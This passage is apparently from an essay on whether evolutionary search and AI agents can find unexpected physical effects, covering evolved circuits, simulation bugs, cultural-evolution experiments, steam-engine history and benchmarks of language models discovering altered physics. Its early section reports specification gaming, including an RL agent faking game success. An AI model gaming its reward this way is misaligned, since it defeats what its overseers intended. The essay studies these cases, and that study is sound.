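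Bird and Layzell conclude that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in a simulation, because a programmer must decide in advance which environmental influences can affect the device. A simulation of the board that left out radio waves could never have produced a radio. A programmer could in principle include all of electromagnetism, but would also have to model the computers, the soldering iron and the position of people's hands. Layzell simulated one of the working oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected it to have, but the simulated version failed to oscillate.

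### Exploits that exist only in software

Searches in simulations also produce many surprises. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers had submitted. One of their categories covers searches that exposed and exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware. Another covers badly chosen fitness functions, where a design scores well without doing what the experimenter wanted. Layzell's radios also fit this second category, because he rewarded strong signals regardless of their source.

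A simple calculation shows how a bug can look like new physics. Suppose a simulated robot has a springy leg that vibrates, and the program updates its position and speed in small steps of time Δt, using the old values of both to calculate the new ones. If ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, each step changes the energy of the vibration from Eₙ to

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1+\omega^2\Delta t^2\right)E_n$$

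With ωΔt = 0.1, the simulated leg gains 1 per cent in energy per time step, whereas a real leg would gain none. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 vibrations, the simulated leg has 21,000 times the energy it started with. A search for robots that travel far will therefore tend to find ones with trembling legs, which would only shake in place if built.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the 2018 collection, covers other kinds of machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. It presents 26 cases, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to fake success. This exploit depends entirely on the game's programming.

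But a search through calculated results can find something real if the calculations are accurate enough. Dharna and colleagues also describe programs proposing quantum optics experiments that physicists first dismissed as impossible but later confirmed. Such a search can find consequences of known laws that people had missed. Board games are the extreme case, since a computer can represent the rules of Go perfectly. Given only those rules, the program AlphaGo Zero played against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones. David Silver, who led the project, describes this as millions of tiny discoveries piled on top of one another.

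The cases in both collections were chosen for being surprising, so neither collection shows how often a search finds something unexpected. They do help show where to look for a physical exploit. A search can find only effects that are present in whatever it tests. In a simulation, those are the effects its programmers included, deliberately or by mistake. A real chip has many more, but a search can find only those that occur under the test conditions. Layzell's board could pick up signals from a computer across the room, but no search on a warm silicon chip would have discovered that mercury loses its electrical resistance at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

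### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People rarely vary things at random, and they learn from others' attempts. Some anthropologists think this is enough to produce sophisticated tools, such as bows and kayaks, even if no one understands why the tools work. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment in Lille, published in 2019, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Participants tried to make the wheel roll faster by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes.

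Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights near the hub make it easier to spin. If a balanced wheel of mass M touches the track at radius r and has dropped a height h, its speed is

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2gh}{1+I/(Mr^2)}}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and I, the moment of inertia, grows with the square of each weight's distance from the centre. The second factor is balance. If the weights are slightly off-centre in the right direction, gravity gives the wheel a better start.

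Derex and colleagues arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and speeds. Students earned money for their own wheel and for the next person's. Average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, where the maximum possible was about 154. The time for the one-metre run fell from about 29 seconds to about 25.

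After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equal. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5. Guessing would give about 3.3. The wheels had improved a lot without any improvement in the students' understanding, at least by this measure.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. This made little difference to the wheels' speed, because most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 6 got a complete one. Those told only about the distance of the weights from the hub mostly built balanced wheels. They understood the effect of distance better than students without a theory but understood balance worse, perhaps partly because they had stopped trying unbalanced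 wheels.

Two later versions of the experiment cast doubt on the claim about understanding. In one, run by François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon and summarised in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, understanding rose along with performance. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the other in Gothenburg with 90 participants and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They also scored the written theories from 0 to 4. These scores rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test were not related to either theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones.

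This objection to the test is good, but it does not show that understanding caused the improvement. Every Gothenburg participant after the first in each chain received a written theory, so later ones may have written better theories partly by copying. Robert Boyd, a co-author of the Lille study, still thinks the evidence favours cultural accumulation over individual reasoning. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he cites a 2015 experiment in which people built virtual totem poles, some with access to other people's work. Learning from others helped more when the task was harder. That result shows that inherited knowledge is valuable, but such knowledge could include explanations as well as designs.

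The wheel is also an easy problem for trial and error. Moving a weight slightly usually changes the speed slightly, so a student can tell when a change has helped, even though a chain had only 25 attempts and the four spokes, with 12 positions each, allow 12⁴, or 20,736, settings. The students also started with sensible intuitions, and concentrated on wheels whose weight was central or shifted in the useful direction. Högberg and colleagues point out that the students couldn't invent anything, since somebody else had already chosen the wheel, the track and the four sliding weights.

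### Steam engines before thermodynamics

The steam engine shows how far practical people can get before the relevant theory exists. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s, James Watt saw that cooling and reheating the cylinder on every stroke wasted most of the steam, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson established the foundations of thermodynamics only around 1850.

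Steam engine builders had no theory of heat engines for more than a century, but they had some useful science. In the 1640s, Evangelista Torricelli had explained that the atmosphere has weight, and demonstrations with pumps and vacuums soon showed how strong its pressure is. It pushes on a piston half a metre across with a force of about two tonnes. Watt made careful measurements of steam and discussed heat with the chemist Joseph Black. The steam engine therefore shows that people can develop a technology without its full theory, but not that they can do it without any theory.

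Refrigeration complicates Yudkowsky's air conditioner example in the same way. In 1834, about 16 years before Clausius stated the second law of thermodynamics, Jacob Perkins patented a machine that cooled by evaporating ether, then compressed and condensed the vapour for reuse. To build such a machine, an inventor needed a good pump and the knowledge that evaporation cools and that compressed vapour turns back into liquid, but he didn't need the second law. An eleventh-century householder lacked most of this, but it is much less than the whole of thermodynamics.

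### Does theory make invention faster?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes *propositional knowledge*, knowing that something is true of nature, from *prescriptive knowledge*, knowing how to do something. Propositional knowledge includes simple facts and catalogues of observations as well as scientific laws. Prescriptive knowledge includes all techniques, from building a pump to breeding cattle. Mokyr argues that for most of history, inventions such as the mechanical clock came in short waves that died out. In the eighteenth century, he argues, the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other. Theory suggested improvements to machines, and the machines raised new questions for theory, which allowed growth to continue.

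*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) presents the first quantitative test of this idea. The data are 285,985 titles printed in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, plus short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. The titles are informative because English publishers of the time filled the title page with a summary that averaged 55 words. Koschnick classifies 6,266 titles in physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias as propositional knowledge, and 4,784 titles on technical subjects, navigation and instruments, together with the patents, as prescriptive knowledge.

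A language model trained on historical texts measures how similar any two titles are in meaning. Koschnick then calculates

$$\text{innovation} = \frac{\text{similarity to later titles in the same field}}{\text{similarity to earlier titles in the same field}}$$

where the later titles are those of the next 20 years. A title scores above 1 if the field came to resemble it more than the field had before. A second ratio measures how much a title borrowed from another field. It divides the title's similarity to recent work in that field by the similarity between earlier titles in the title's own field and the same work, so a title counts as borrowing if it resembles the other field more than its predecessors did. The test is whether, among titles in the same field and year, those that borrowed more from the other kind of knowledge were also more innovative.

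At the start of the seventeenth century, the relationship was neutral or negative. The negative effect gradually faded, and the relationship first turned positive around 1740, about when Mokyr's account predicts. Borrowing from 14 apparently unrelated fields, including poetry, drama and travel writing, showed no such pattern. The results also held when Koschnick had a language model rewrite every title in a plainer style, so a change in the fashion for titles is a less likely explanation. In the second half of the eighteenth century, patents that drew more on propositional knowledge also received more citations.

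The main results are still associations. Koschnick finds that fellows of the Royal Society and university-educated authors borrowed more across fields, but such people might have written more influential books anyway. The innovation score measures whether later titles resembled an earlier one, not whether a machine worked better, and it misses inventions that people kept secret. Even so, the timing is hard to explain if, as some historians have thought, theory contributed nothing to practice before the nineteenth century.

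The negative relationship in the early years fits the fact that much of the available theory was wrong. Koschnick gives the example of suction pumps. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a pump could lift water to any height, but pumps failed at about 10 metres. Shipbuilders and bridge builders got into similar trouble by enlarging a good design in proportion. If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight rises eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so the load on each square centimetre doubles. Someone with no theory might have enlarged the design more cautiously.

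### What a good theory adds

Theory can narrow a search before it is good enough to give the right answer, as it did for the waterwheel. Koschnick draws on the historian Terry Reynolds, who found that builders traditionally made a change and saw whether the wheel ran better. Eighteenth-century engineers such as John Smeaton instead used working models and measured one quantity at a time, often starting from a question physicists were debating. The physicists' first predictions were usually wrong, but engineers used them to decide what to measure. The improved designs captured 60 to 80 per cent of the water's energy, compared with about 30 to 40 per cent for traditional wheels. Pickard had no such theory to guide him when he tested minerals for his radio detector.

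A theory also says what will happen when conditions change. Once people understood that the atmosphere pushes water up a pump, they could calculate the greatest possible height:

$$h = \frac{p}{\rho g} \approx \frac{101{,}000}{1{,}000\times 9.8} \approx 10.3\ \text{metres}$$

Here p is the air pressure in pascals and ρ is the density of water in kilograms per cubic metre. A pump maker who had learned the 10-metre limit by experience would have been surprised on a mountain 3,000 metres high, where the pressure is lower and the limit is about 7 metres. Someone who knew the formula could have calculated the lower limit in advance.

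*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues against reading too much into the wheel experiment, using the example of manioc, a root that can be poisonous. People have prepared it for generations without knowing what each step does, and the procedure works as long as nothing changes. If an ingredient runs out or the plant is different, they need to know which steps matter and why. Thompson had the same problem with his circuit. He didn't know how it kept time, so he couldn't adjust it for a cold room. He proposed more trial and error, scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. This might well produce a sturdier circuit, but only for the range of conditions that somebody had thought to include.

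Theory can also direct attention to something nobody has tried. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no engine can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where T_h and T_c are the temperatures, measured from absolute zero, at which the engine takes in and gives out heat. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is about 19 per cent. No amount of tinkering with valves could get past it, but a hotter engine could. Some builders had already found by experience that steam at higher pressure, which is also hotter, saved fuel. The formula showed how much more there was to gain, since at 800 °C the limit is about 72 per cent.

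In the early 1890s, Rudolf Diesel used this theory to design an engine that burned fuel inside the cylinder, in air that compression alone had made hot enough to ignite it. His original plan required pressures he couldn't achieve, and he spent about four years testing and altering engines in Augsburg. The engine that finally succeeded, in 1897, turned about 26 per cent of the fuel's energy into work, much more than steam engines of the time did but far less than he had hoped.

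## Can current AI models discover unfamiliar physical laws by experiment?

Researchers now test whether language models can work out how things behave in a simulated laboratory, using a limited number of experiments. If the laboratory followed ordinary physics, good results would be weak evidence of discovery, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of gravity can write down the inverse-square law without looking at the data.

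Altered-physics tests change the laws so that a model can't rely on recalling them. Suppose the force between two bodies is inversely proportional to the distance to the power 1.5. Doubling the distance then divides the force by about 2.8, instead of 4 under Newton's law. Applying Newton's law would give the wrong answer, and the new exponent isn't in the training data, so the model has to find it by measurement. The model can still draw on calculus, programming and many possible force laws from its training, so we can learn little from these tests about an agent that starts with no physics. Researchers could also train a model only on texts written before a particular discovery, but altering the laws works with existing models.

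### Hiding the labels, then changing the formulas

A milder approach keeps the real laws but hides what the quantities mean. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into simulations. In each one, the model can run up to 100 experiments to find the equation that connects the inputs to the result. For each experiment, it chooses values for some input quantities and observes the result.

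At level 1, the model gets a description of the physical set-up and the meaning of every variable, so it could in principle derive the equation without running anything. Level 2 leaves out the description of the set-up. Level 3 also leaves out the meanings of the variables, and level 4 replaces suggestive names such as m and v with var_1 and var_2. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
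|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 49 | 36 | 31 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 63 | 41 | 32 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 21 | 22 | 12 |

Each model's success rate fell by about half between the first level and the last. Experiments made up for some of the missing information. On the problems it solved, o4-mini ran about 7 experiments at level 1 and about 20 at level 4. But when a problem had ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini solved it only at level 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models rely on prior knowledge in complicated cases because they can't design good enough experiments. Even level 4 doesn't fully separate discovery from recall, because the laws are real and a model might recognise a familiar formula despite the anonymous labels.

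NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same year, changes the formulas themselves. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each built on a modified textbook law whose units still balance. In some tasks the law is part of a larger system, and the model sees only the law's indirect effects. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 30 per cent of the complex tasks and that even minimal measurement noise halved their performance. In NewtonBench the model also knows from the start which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, whereas real discoverers have to find this out.

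### Twenty-two strange worlds

In DiscoverPhysics, released in May 2026, Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds in which particles move on a plane under unusual laws. In one world, the force decays exponentially beyond a certain distance. In another, space itself pushes everything steadily in one direction. Others contain invisible mass or particles that look alike but behave differently. The team published 11 of the worlds and kept the rest private.

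The model is warned in the opening prompt that the physics may differ from ours, and then has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In a typical world, it places test particles, sets their speeds and sometimes their charges or masses, and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions with about 5 per cent noise. The model can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. At the end, it submits an explanation in words and a law written as code.

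To pass, the law has to predict the paths of new test particles well enough that

$$\frac{\text{mean squared error in position}}{\text{variance of the true paths}} < 0.1$$

and the explanation has to score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, does the scoring by comparing the explanation with a marking scheme that people wrote for each world.

Eleven models made five attempts at every world. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed half the worlds at least once, but only 26 per cent of its single attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent of the worlds at least once and 22 per cent in a single attempt. No model with downloadable weights passed more than 9 per cent of the worlds in five attempts, and four of the eleven passed none. The single-attempt figures may be more relevant, because an agent would have to work out which of its five attempts was right before acting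 on a law.

### One world, two attempts

In the world called oscillator, a fixed particle pulls a probe in and pushes it away by turns. The probe's acceleration towards the centre is

$$a = \frac{5}{2\pi}\,\frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{\cos(\pi t/2)}{r}$$

where r is the distance between them, t is the time since the start, p₁ is the strength of the source and p₂ is the probe's inertia. The cosine reverses the force every two units of time.

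In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began by releasing probes from several places and measuring them at several times. It noticed that their velocities rose and fell, so in the second round it measured over much longer periods. In the third, it concluded that the force itself changed with time and asked for a fit, which matched the data well. It submitted the correct law after four rounds.

A second run of the same model in the same world differed only in the random choices the model makes as it generates text. The early data looked like a steady force proportional to 1/r, and the model next measured at very short times. The force looks constant there because the cosine is still 0.99 when t is 0.1. A request for a fit then failed with an error. The model measured at even shorter times, became more confident, and submitted the steady force as its answer after five rounds.

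More data of the same kind would never have corrected the mistake, because the two laws give almost the same predictions at short times. A single measurement at t = 2 of a probe released from rest a long way out would have been enough, because the probe has almost stopped again by then, whereas under a steady pull it would still be speeding up. Interventions can reveal more than passive data, but only if the agent picks ones for which its rival theories predict different results.

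Wiemann and colleagues tested how much the choice of experiments matters by replacing the starting positions each model chose with random ones. The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better with their own experiments, while the models with downloadable weights did about equally well either way. Opus kept improving when allowed more rounds of experiments, up to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead when allowed only a few rounds, but beyond four its pass rate and explanations stopped improving significantly, even though its predictions kept getting more accurate. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the constants.

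### Things the models didn't think of

The two leading models failed most consistently when something important was hidden. One world contains 30 fixed particles that look identical but belong to three species. Two species attract, with relative strengths 1 and 3, and the third repels with strength 2. Each model tried this world five times, and all ten submitted laws gave every particle the same strength. In two runs, Opus worked out from the data that the particles differed, but then dismissed the finding as overfitting to noise. Neither model released a probe close to a single isolated particle, which would have measured that particle's strength directly.

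The dark-matter world has 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones. Neither model proposed in any run that anything invisible was present. In one run, Opus found that probes near the particles accelerated 6.7 times as much as its model of the visible ones predicted, but it attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. Dark matter must have appeared many times in both models' training data, so they knew the concept but failed to apply it.

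Some other failures had little to do with discovery. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right law, but their code went wrong when a particle flew straight through the source. The marking of explanations also has problems. In another world, Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, proposed an inverse-square force of strength 0.16 and predicted the test paths almost perfectly. The judge gave its explanation half marks because it didn't name the "fractional" field equation that defines that world. In two dimensions, one version of that equation produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/2π, or about 0.16, so the model had probably found the right force.

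### What happens without a hint?

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Nobody told Pickard that his radio would work without its battery, and a model would get no hint of a physical exploit that nobody foresaw. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongChang, a test from October 2026 that omits the hint. The model is placed in a simulated room with some balls, and sometimes a box, and told to explore freely and report what it learns. It can push, throw, hold and release objects, and it can design apparatus such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. It has up to 100 turns.

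One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes a single law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, every third collision between the red ball and the blue ball makes both jump. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol judges the reports. It counts a discovery only if the report correctly states the law, including the conditions under which it applies, and the recorded experiments support everything the report claims.

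GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered scenes (16.7 per cent), with three runs per scene. The other eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7, made none.

A model can fail here by not noticing an anomaly, not identifying the law behind it, or not supporting its answer with evidence. Noticing made the difference in Scene 15, where a constant force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. While GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball, the red one began to move by itself. The model put off its planned collision test, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also restarted the delay, and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

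Scene 12 shows how a model can work out a law from an anomaly. A red ball and a blue ball collided and changed colour, then collided again and changed back. Everything seen so far fit two explanations: either balls swap colours when they touch, or each ball flips between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra knocked two red balls together, since swapping would leave both red and flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

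More often, GPT-6 Astra stopped before it had the whole law. The judge found its evidence adequate in 98 per cent of the altered runs but its law correct in only 19 per cent. In one report, it correctly concluded that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but it didn't establish how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7 per cent of runs, as often as GPT-6 Astra made full discoveries, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. A single unsupported claim can be enough for a report to fail that check. Someone who only wanted to exploit an effect might need less than the judge requires, since knowing that two particular balls attract each other could be enough to move one with the other.

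When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent. It still missed most of the laws, so noticing that something was odd can't have been its only difficulty. When they took away its ability to build apparatus, the rate fell to 4.8 per cent (2 of 42 runs). Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions still open.

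These comparisons rest on few runs. If tool building made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7 and 2 successes would still occur by chance about one time in six. If the clue made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 12 and 7 successes would occur about three times in ten. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models is much harder to explain by chance, because those models together had 462 opportunities to make a discovery.

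The ordinary scene tested whether models would report strange physics when there was none. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports for claiming altered laws or for giving unsupported explanations of normal behaviour. A DeepSeek model, for example, pushed a ball equally hard on two surfaces, saw it roll further on a grey tile, and decided that the tile had less friction. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's three reports on this scene. An agent that often makes such mistakes would spend much of its time chasing exploits that don't exist.

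### Improving the agent without changing the model

Several groups have changed the procedure around the language models without changing the models themselves. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) has the model maintain several competing causal explanations. The model must make a prediction from each explanation before an experiment, and it picks the experiment on which the predictions differ most. It then repairs the explanations that failed and checks the repaired versions against all the earlier data. Choosing experiments this way might have led Opus to try longer times in the second oscillator run, if one of the competing explanations had included a changing force.

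With this procedure, GPT-5.5's success on single attempts at DiscoverPhysics rose from 7 to 56 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 2 to 38 per cent. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the original results, because Wiemann and colleagues measured 22 per cent for GPT-5.5 on all 22 worlds, while Zhao and colleagues seem to have used only the 11 public ones, whose laws and marking schemes other researchers can obtain. A test on the private worlds would rule out that the designers had tuned their method to the public ones. The improvement is still large, and the underlying models didn't change.

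He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, used a simpler method. They replayed 31 old DiscoverPhysics runs and found that some models had submitted laws that contradicted their own data, while others had never tested the conditions in which their law would fail. So after every experiment, they showed the model how far its current law was from the data relative to the noise, and which ranges of variables such as speed and distance it had covered. In the world with three hidden species, the display showed that the model's law fit much worse than noise could explain, and the model began to suspect that the particles differed. It found the correct ratio of 1 to 3 to −2, and its explanation scored 1.0, compared with 0.4 for a run without the display. This is a single example, but it comes from a world where the two leading models had failed ten times out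 of ten.

The latest scores, from November 2026, show smaller gains. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models keep a tree of hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each one, and review it before submitting. The share of public DiscoverPhysics worlds that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed in three attempts rose from 18 to 36 per cent (two worlds to four). Its predictions became ten times more accurate, but its average explanation score fell slightly. On NewtonBench, the best average score was 72 per cent, from a model called Muse-Glimmer-30B, which found 94 per cent of the easy laws when they stood alone but only 17 per cent of the hard ones inside complex systems.

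Yu and colleagues also looked at why runs on NewtonBench fail. They found that in a quarter of its runs, a smaller Gemini model made claims that its own measurements didn't support, and in 16 per cent it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. The tree reduced these shares to 20 and 10 per cent. It did less to stop the model from considering too narrow a range of hypotheses. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that agents also don't consistently pick the best law from the candidates they have already produced.

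Models can also carry lessons from one run to the next. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), a model turned its past experiments into a short list of strategies and common mistakes, which it read before trying again. Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another. Some of the improvement may come from memory rather than better experimenting, since the model had practised in the same worlds. In the oscillator world, showing it only the records of earlier runs raised the score to 0.82.

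The same team also tested models on puzzles that follow ordinary mechanics, such as where to drop a ball so that a catapult throws another ball into a basket. The models know all the relevant laws, but on the two hardest puzzles Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded without experiments, because a tiny change in where the first ball drops can send the other somewhere completely different. Given only the list of lessons from earlier trials, it solved 19 per cent, or 45 per cent when it could reason for longer. When it could also run simulations, it solved 91 per cent. It knew the laws but not some of their consequences, which it could learn far more efficiently from experiments than from reasoning.

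### How far can we trust these scores?

The simulated worlds are much simpler than a real laboratory. DiscoverPhysics uses at most about 35 particles, and no instrument drifts or breaks. People also wrote every law, so the tests show whether a model can recover a planted effect, but not whether it can find one that nobody has thought of. The worlds may also be unfairly hard. Real laws fit together, so knowing one often helps to guess another, but known physics gives no reason to expect an invented rule such as two balls jumping at every third collision.

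Language models do most of the marking, and they may favour models from their own company. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the explanations in DiscoverPhysics, where another Claude model came top. Wiemann and colleagues point out that this judge still rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the models had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds. In LongChang, an OpenAI model judged the reports, and the two models that did best on evidence were also OpenAI's. This doesn't show that the judge was biased, but adding a second judge from another company would be an easy way to check.

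None of these three tests reports how well people do, so it is also hard to know what a good score would be. A physicist with 16 rounds of experiments might find the hidden particles easily, or might miss them too. The nearest thing to a human comparison comes from *EurekaBench* (2026), which gives agents observations from real research, such as disagreements between models of fusion reactors, and asks them to find the mechanism. The agents predicted results more accurately than human scientists had, but were much worse at drawing scientific insight from their models.

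Scores like these also go out of date quickly. In the original DiscoverPhysics tests, GPT-5.4 passed 0.9 per cent of single attempts, and the next version, GPT-5.5, passed 22 per cent. The DiscoverPhysics results described here don't include GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than both and is the only model to discover anything in LongChang.

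## Could a model trained only on older texts reach later physics?

Researchers can also separate discovery from recall by keeping the real laws of physics but withholding the answer from the training data. A vintage language model is trained only on texts written before a chosen date. If it makes a discovery that people first made after that date, it can't have recalled it.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Elon Musk's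 objection that Einstein was so exceptional that the test defines superintelligence instead.

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had already worked out a more careful procedure in *The Einstein Test*. The developers first fix their AI's design and training method. A committee reveals which past insight it has chosen, such as special relativity, only after that, so nobody can tune the system for it. The AI trains on everything recorded before the insight. Historians of science then write questions that puzzled people at the time, without hinting at the answer or that one exists. The AI may ask for experiments, and a separate team supplies the results if people of the period could have done them. The AI passes if its ideas are formally equivalent to the original ones, and fails if it is wrong or gives up.

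Benrimoh and colleagues' test leaves out discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search. That would exclude Pickard's accident with the battery and Layzell's evolved radio, so the test covers only some of the ways an agent might find a physical exploit.

Hassabis's version, as reported, doesn't mention experiments. If a model passed without experiments, that would show that thought and existing records can be enough to reach a missing law. The records would contain centuries of measurements, so we would learn little about whether a few frames of a falling apple are enough. In the version that allows experiments, the examiners would also have to check whether the AI had asked for any.

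The examiners know the answer, which can make a success look more impressive than it is. Suppose a model produces 1,000 theories of gravity and a physicist spots Einstein's among them. The physicist's choice supplied about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. A real discoverer would have to pick the right theory without already knowing it. General relativity is also an unusually favourable case, since Einstein reached it largely by thinking. Quantum mechanics took many physicists and a quarter of a century of experiments, so a model that passed the 1911 test might not get nearly as far towards discovering it.

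A failure would also be hard to interpret. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that AI systems benefit from far more data than survives from earlier periods, so a system that failed this test might still make new discoveries with today's data.

### How much does the cutoff give away?

By 1911 Einstein had already published part of the theory. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, dates its central idea to 1907, when Einstein realised that someone falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. This led to the equivalence principle, which holds that within a small region, nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 Einstein used it to calculate how much the sun bends starlight that passes its edge:

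$$\alpha_{1911} = \frac{2GM}{Rc^2} \approx 0.87\ \text{arcseconds} \qquad \alpha_{1915} = \frac{4GM}{Rc^2} \approx 1.75\ \text{arcseconds}$$

Here M and R are the sun's mass and radius. The 1911 result is half the correct value because it includes gravity's effect on time but not on space, as *Cartographing Gravity* (2026) explains.

A model with texts up to the end of 1911 could therefore have read the equivalence principle and Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the amount that general relativity gives. It would still have had to find the right mathematics and equations. Einstein did not realize until 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he learned with Marcel Grossmann's help. They soon came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, which took two more years to correct.

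The date of the training texts also affects how plausible a later theory looks. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes giving a theory a higher initial probability if it agrees with principles that physicists already trust. Under that rule, general relativity would have been strongly disfavoured given the physics of 1900, but favoured over Newton's theory given the physics of 1915. The rule is a reconstruction made with hindsight, but it suggests that adding texts from a few more years could matter a great deal.

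*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a harder version of the test, in which the model is trained only on texts up to 1901 and must produce the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Its training texts would then not include the equivalence principle.

### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla tried something close to this in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). Hla trained a language model from scratch on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900, filtered to remove later material. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hla then trained it further, using a modern language model to score its answers, and asked it about black-body radiation (the light that hot objects give off), the photoelectric effect and relativity.

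Before this later training, the model tended towards classical concepts. Afterwards it occasionally produced a correct fragment, such as the idea that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. It didn't work out any of the theories, and Hla doubted that such a small model was doing any meaningful reasoning.

The prompts had also done much of the discoverer's work, as the photoelectric effect shows. Light can knock electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a continuous wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact brighter light releases more electrons, but the greatest energy any of them has depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets:

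$$K_{\max} = hf - W$$

Here K_max is the greatest energy an electron can have as it leaves, h is Planck's constant, f is the frequency of the light, and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, which is enough to free an electron. A packet of orange light carries about 2.1 electronvolts, so orange light can't free electrons however bright the lamp is.

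Someone who describes these observations and asks for an explanation has already picked a few facts out of all of nineteenth-century physics. They have also implied that the accepted theory fails and that a better one exists. From there, the idea of packets is a fairly short step. The description may even include evidence from after the cutoff, because Philipp Lenard didn't report until 1902 that an electron's maximum energy doesn't depend on the light's brightness. Silas Barta's objection to the program that found conservation laws, that people had supplied most of the answer before the machine started, also applies here.

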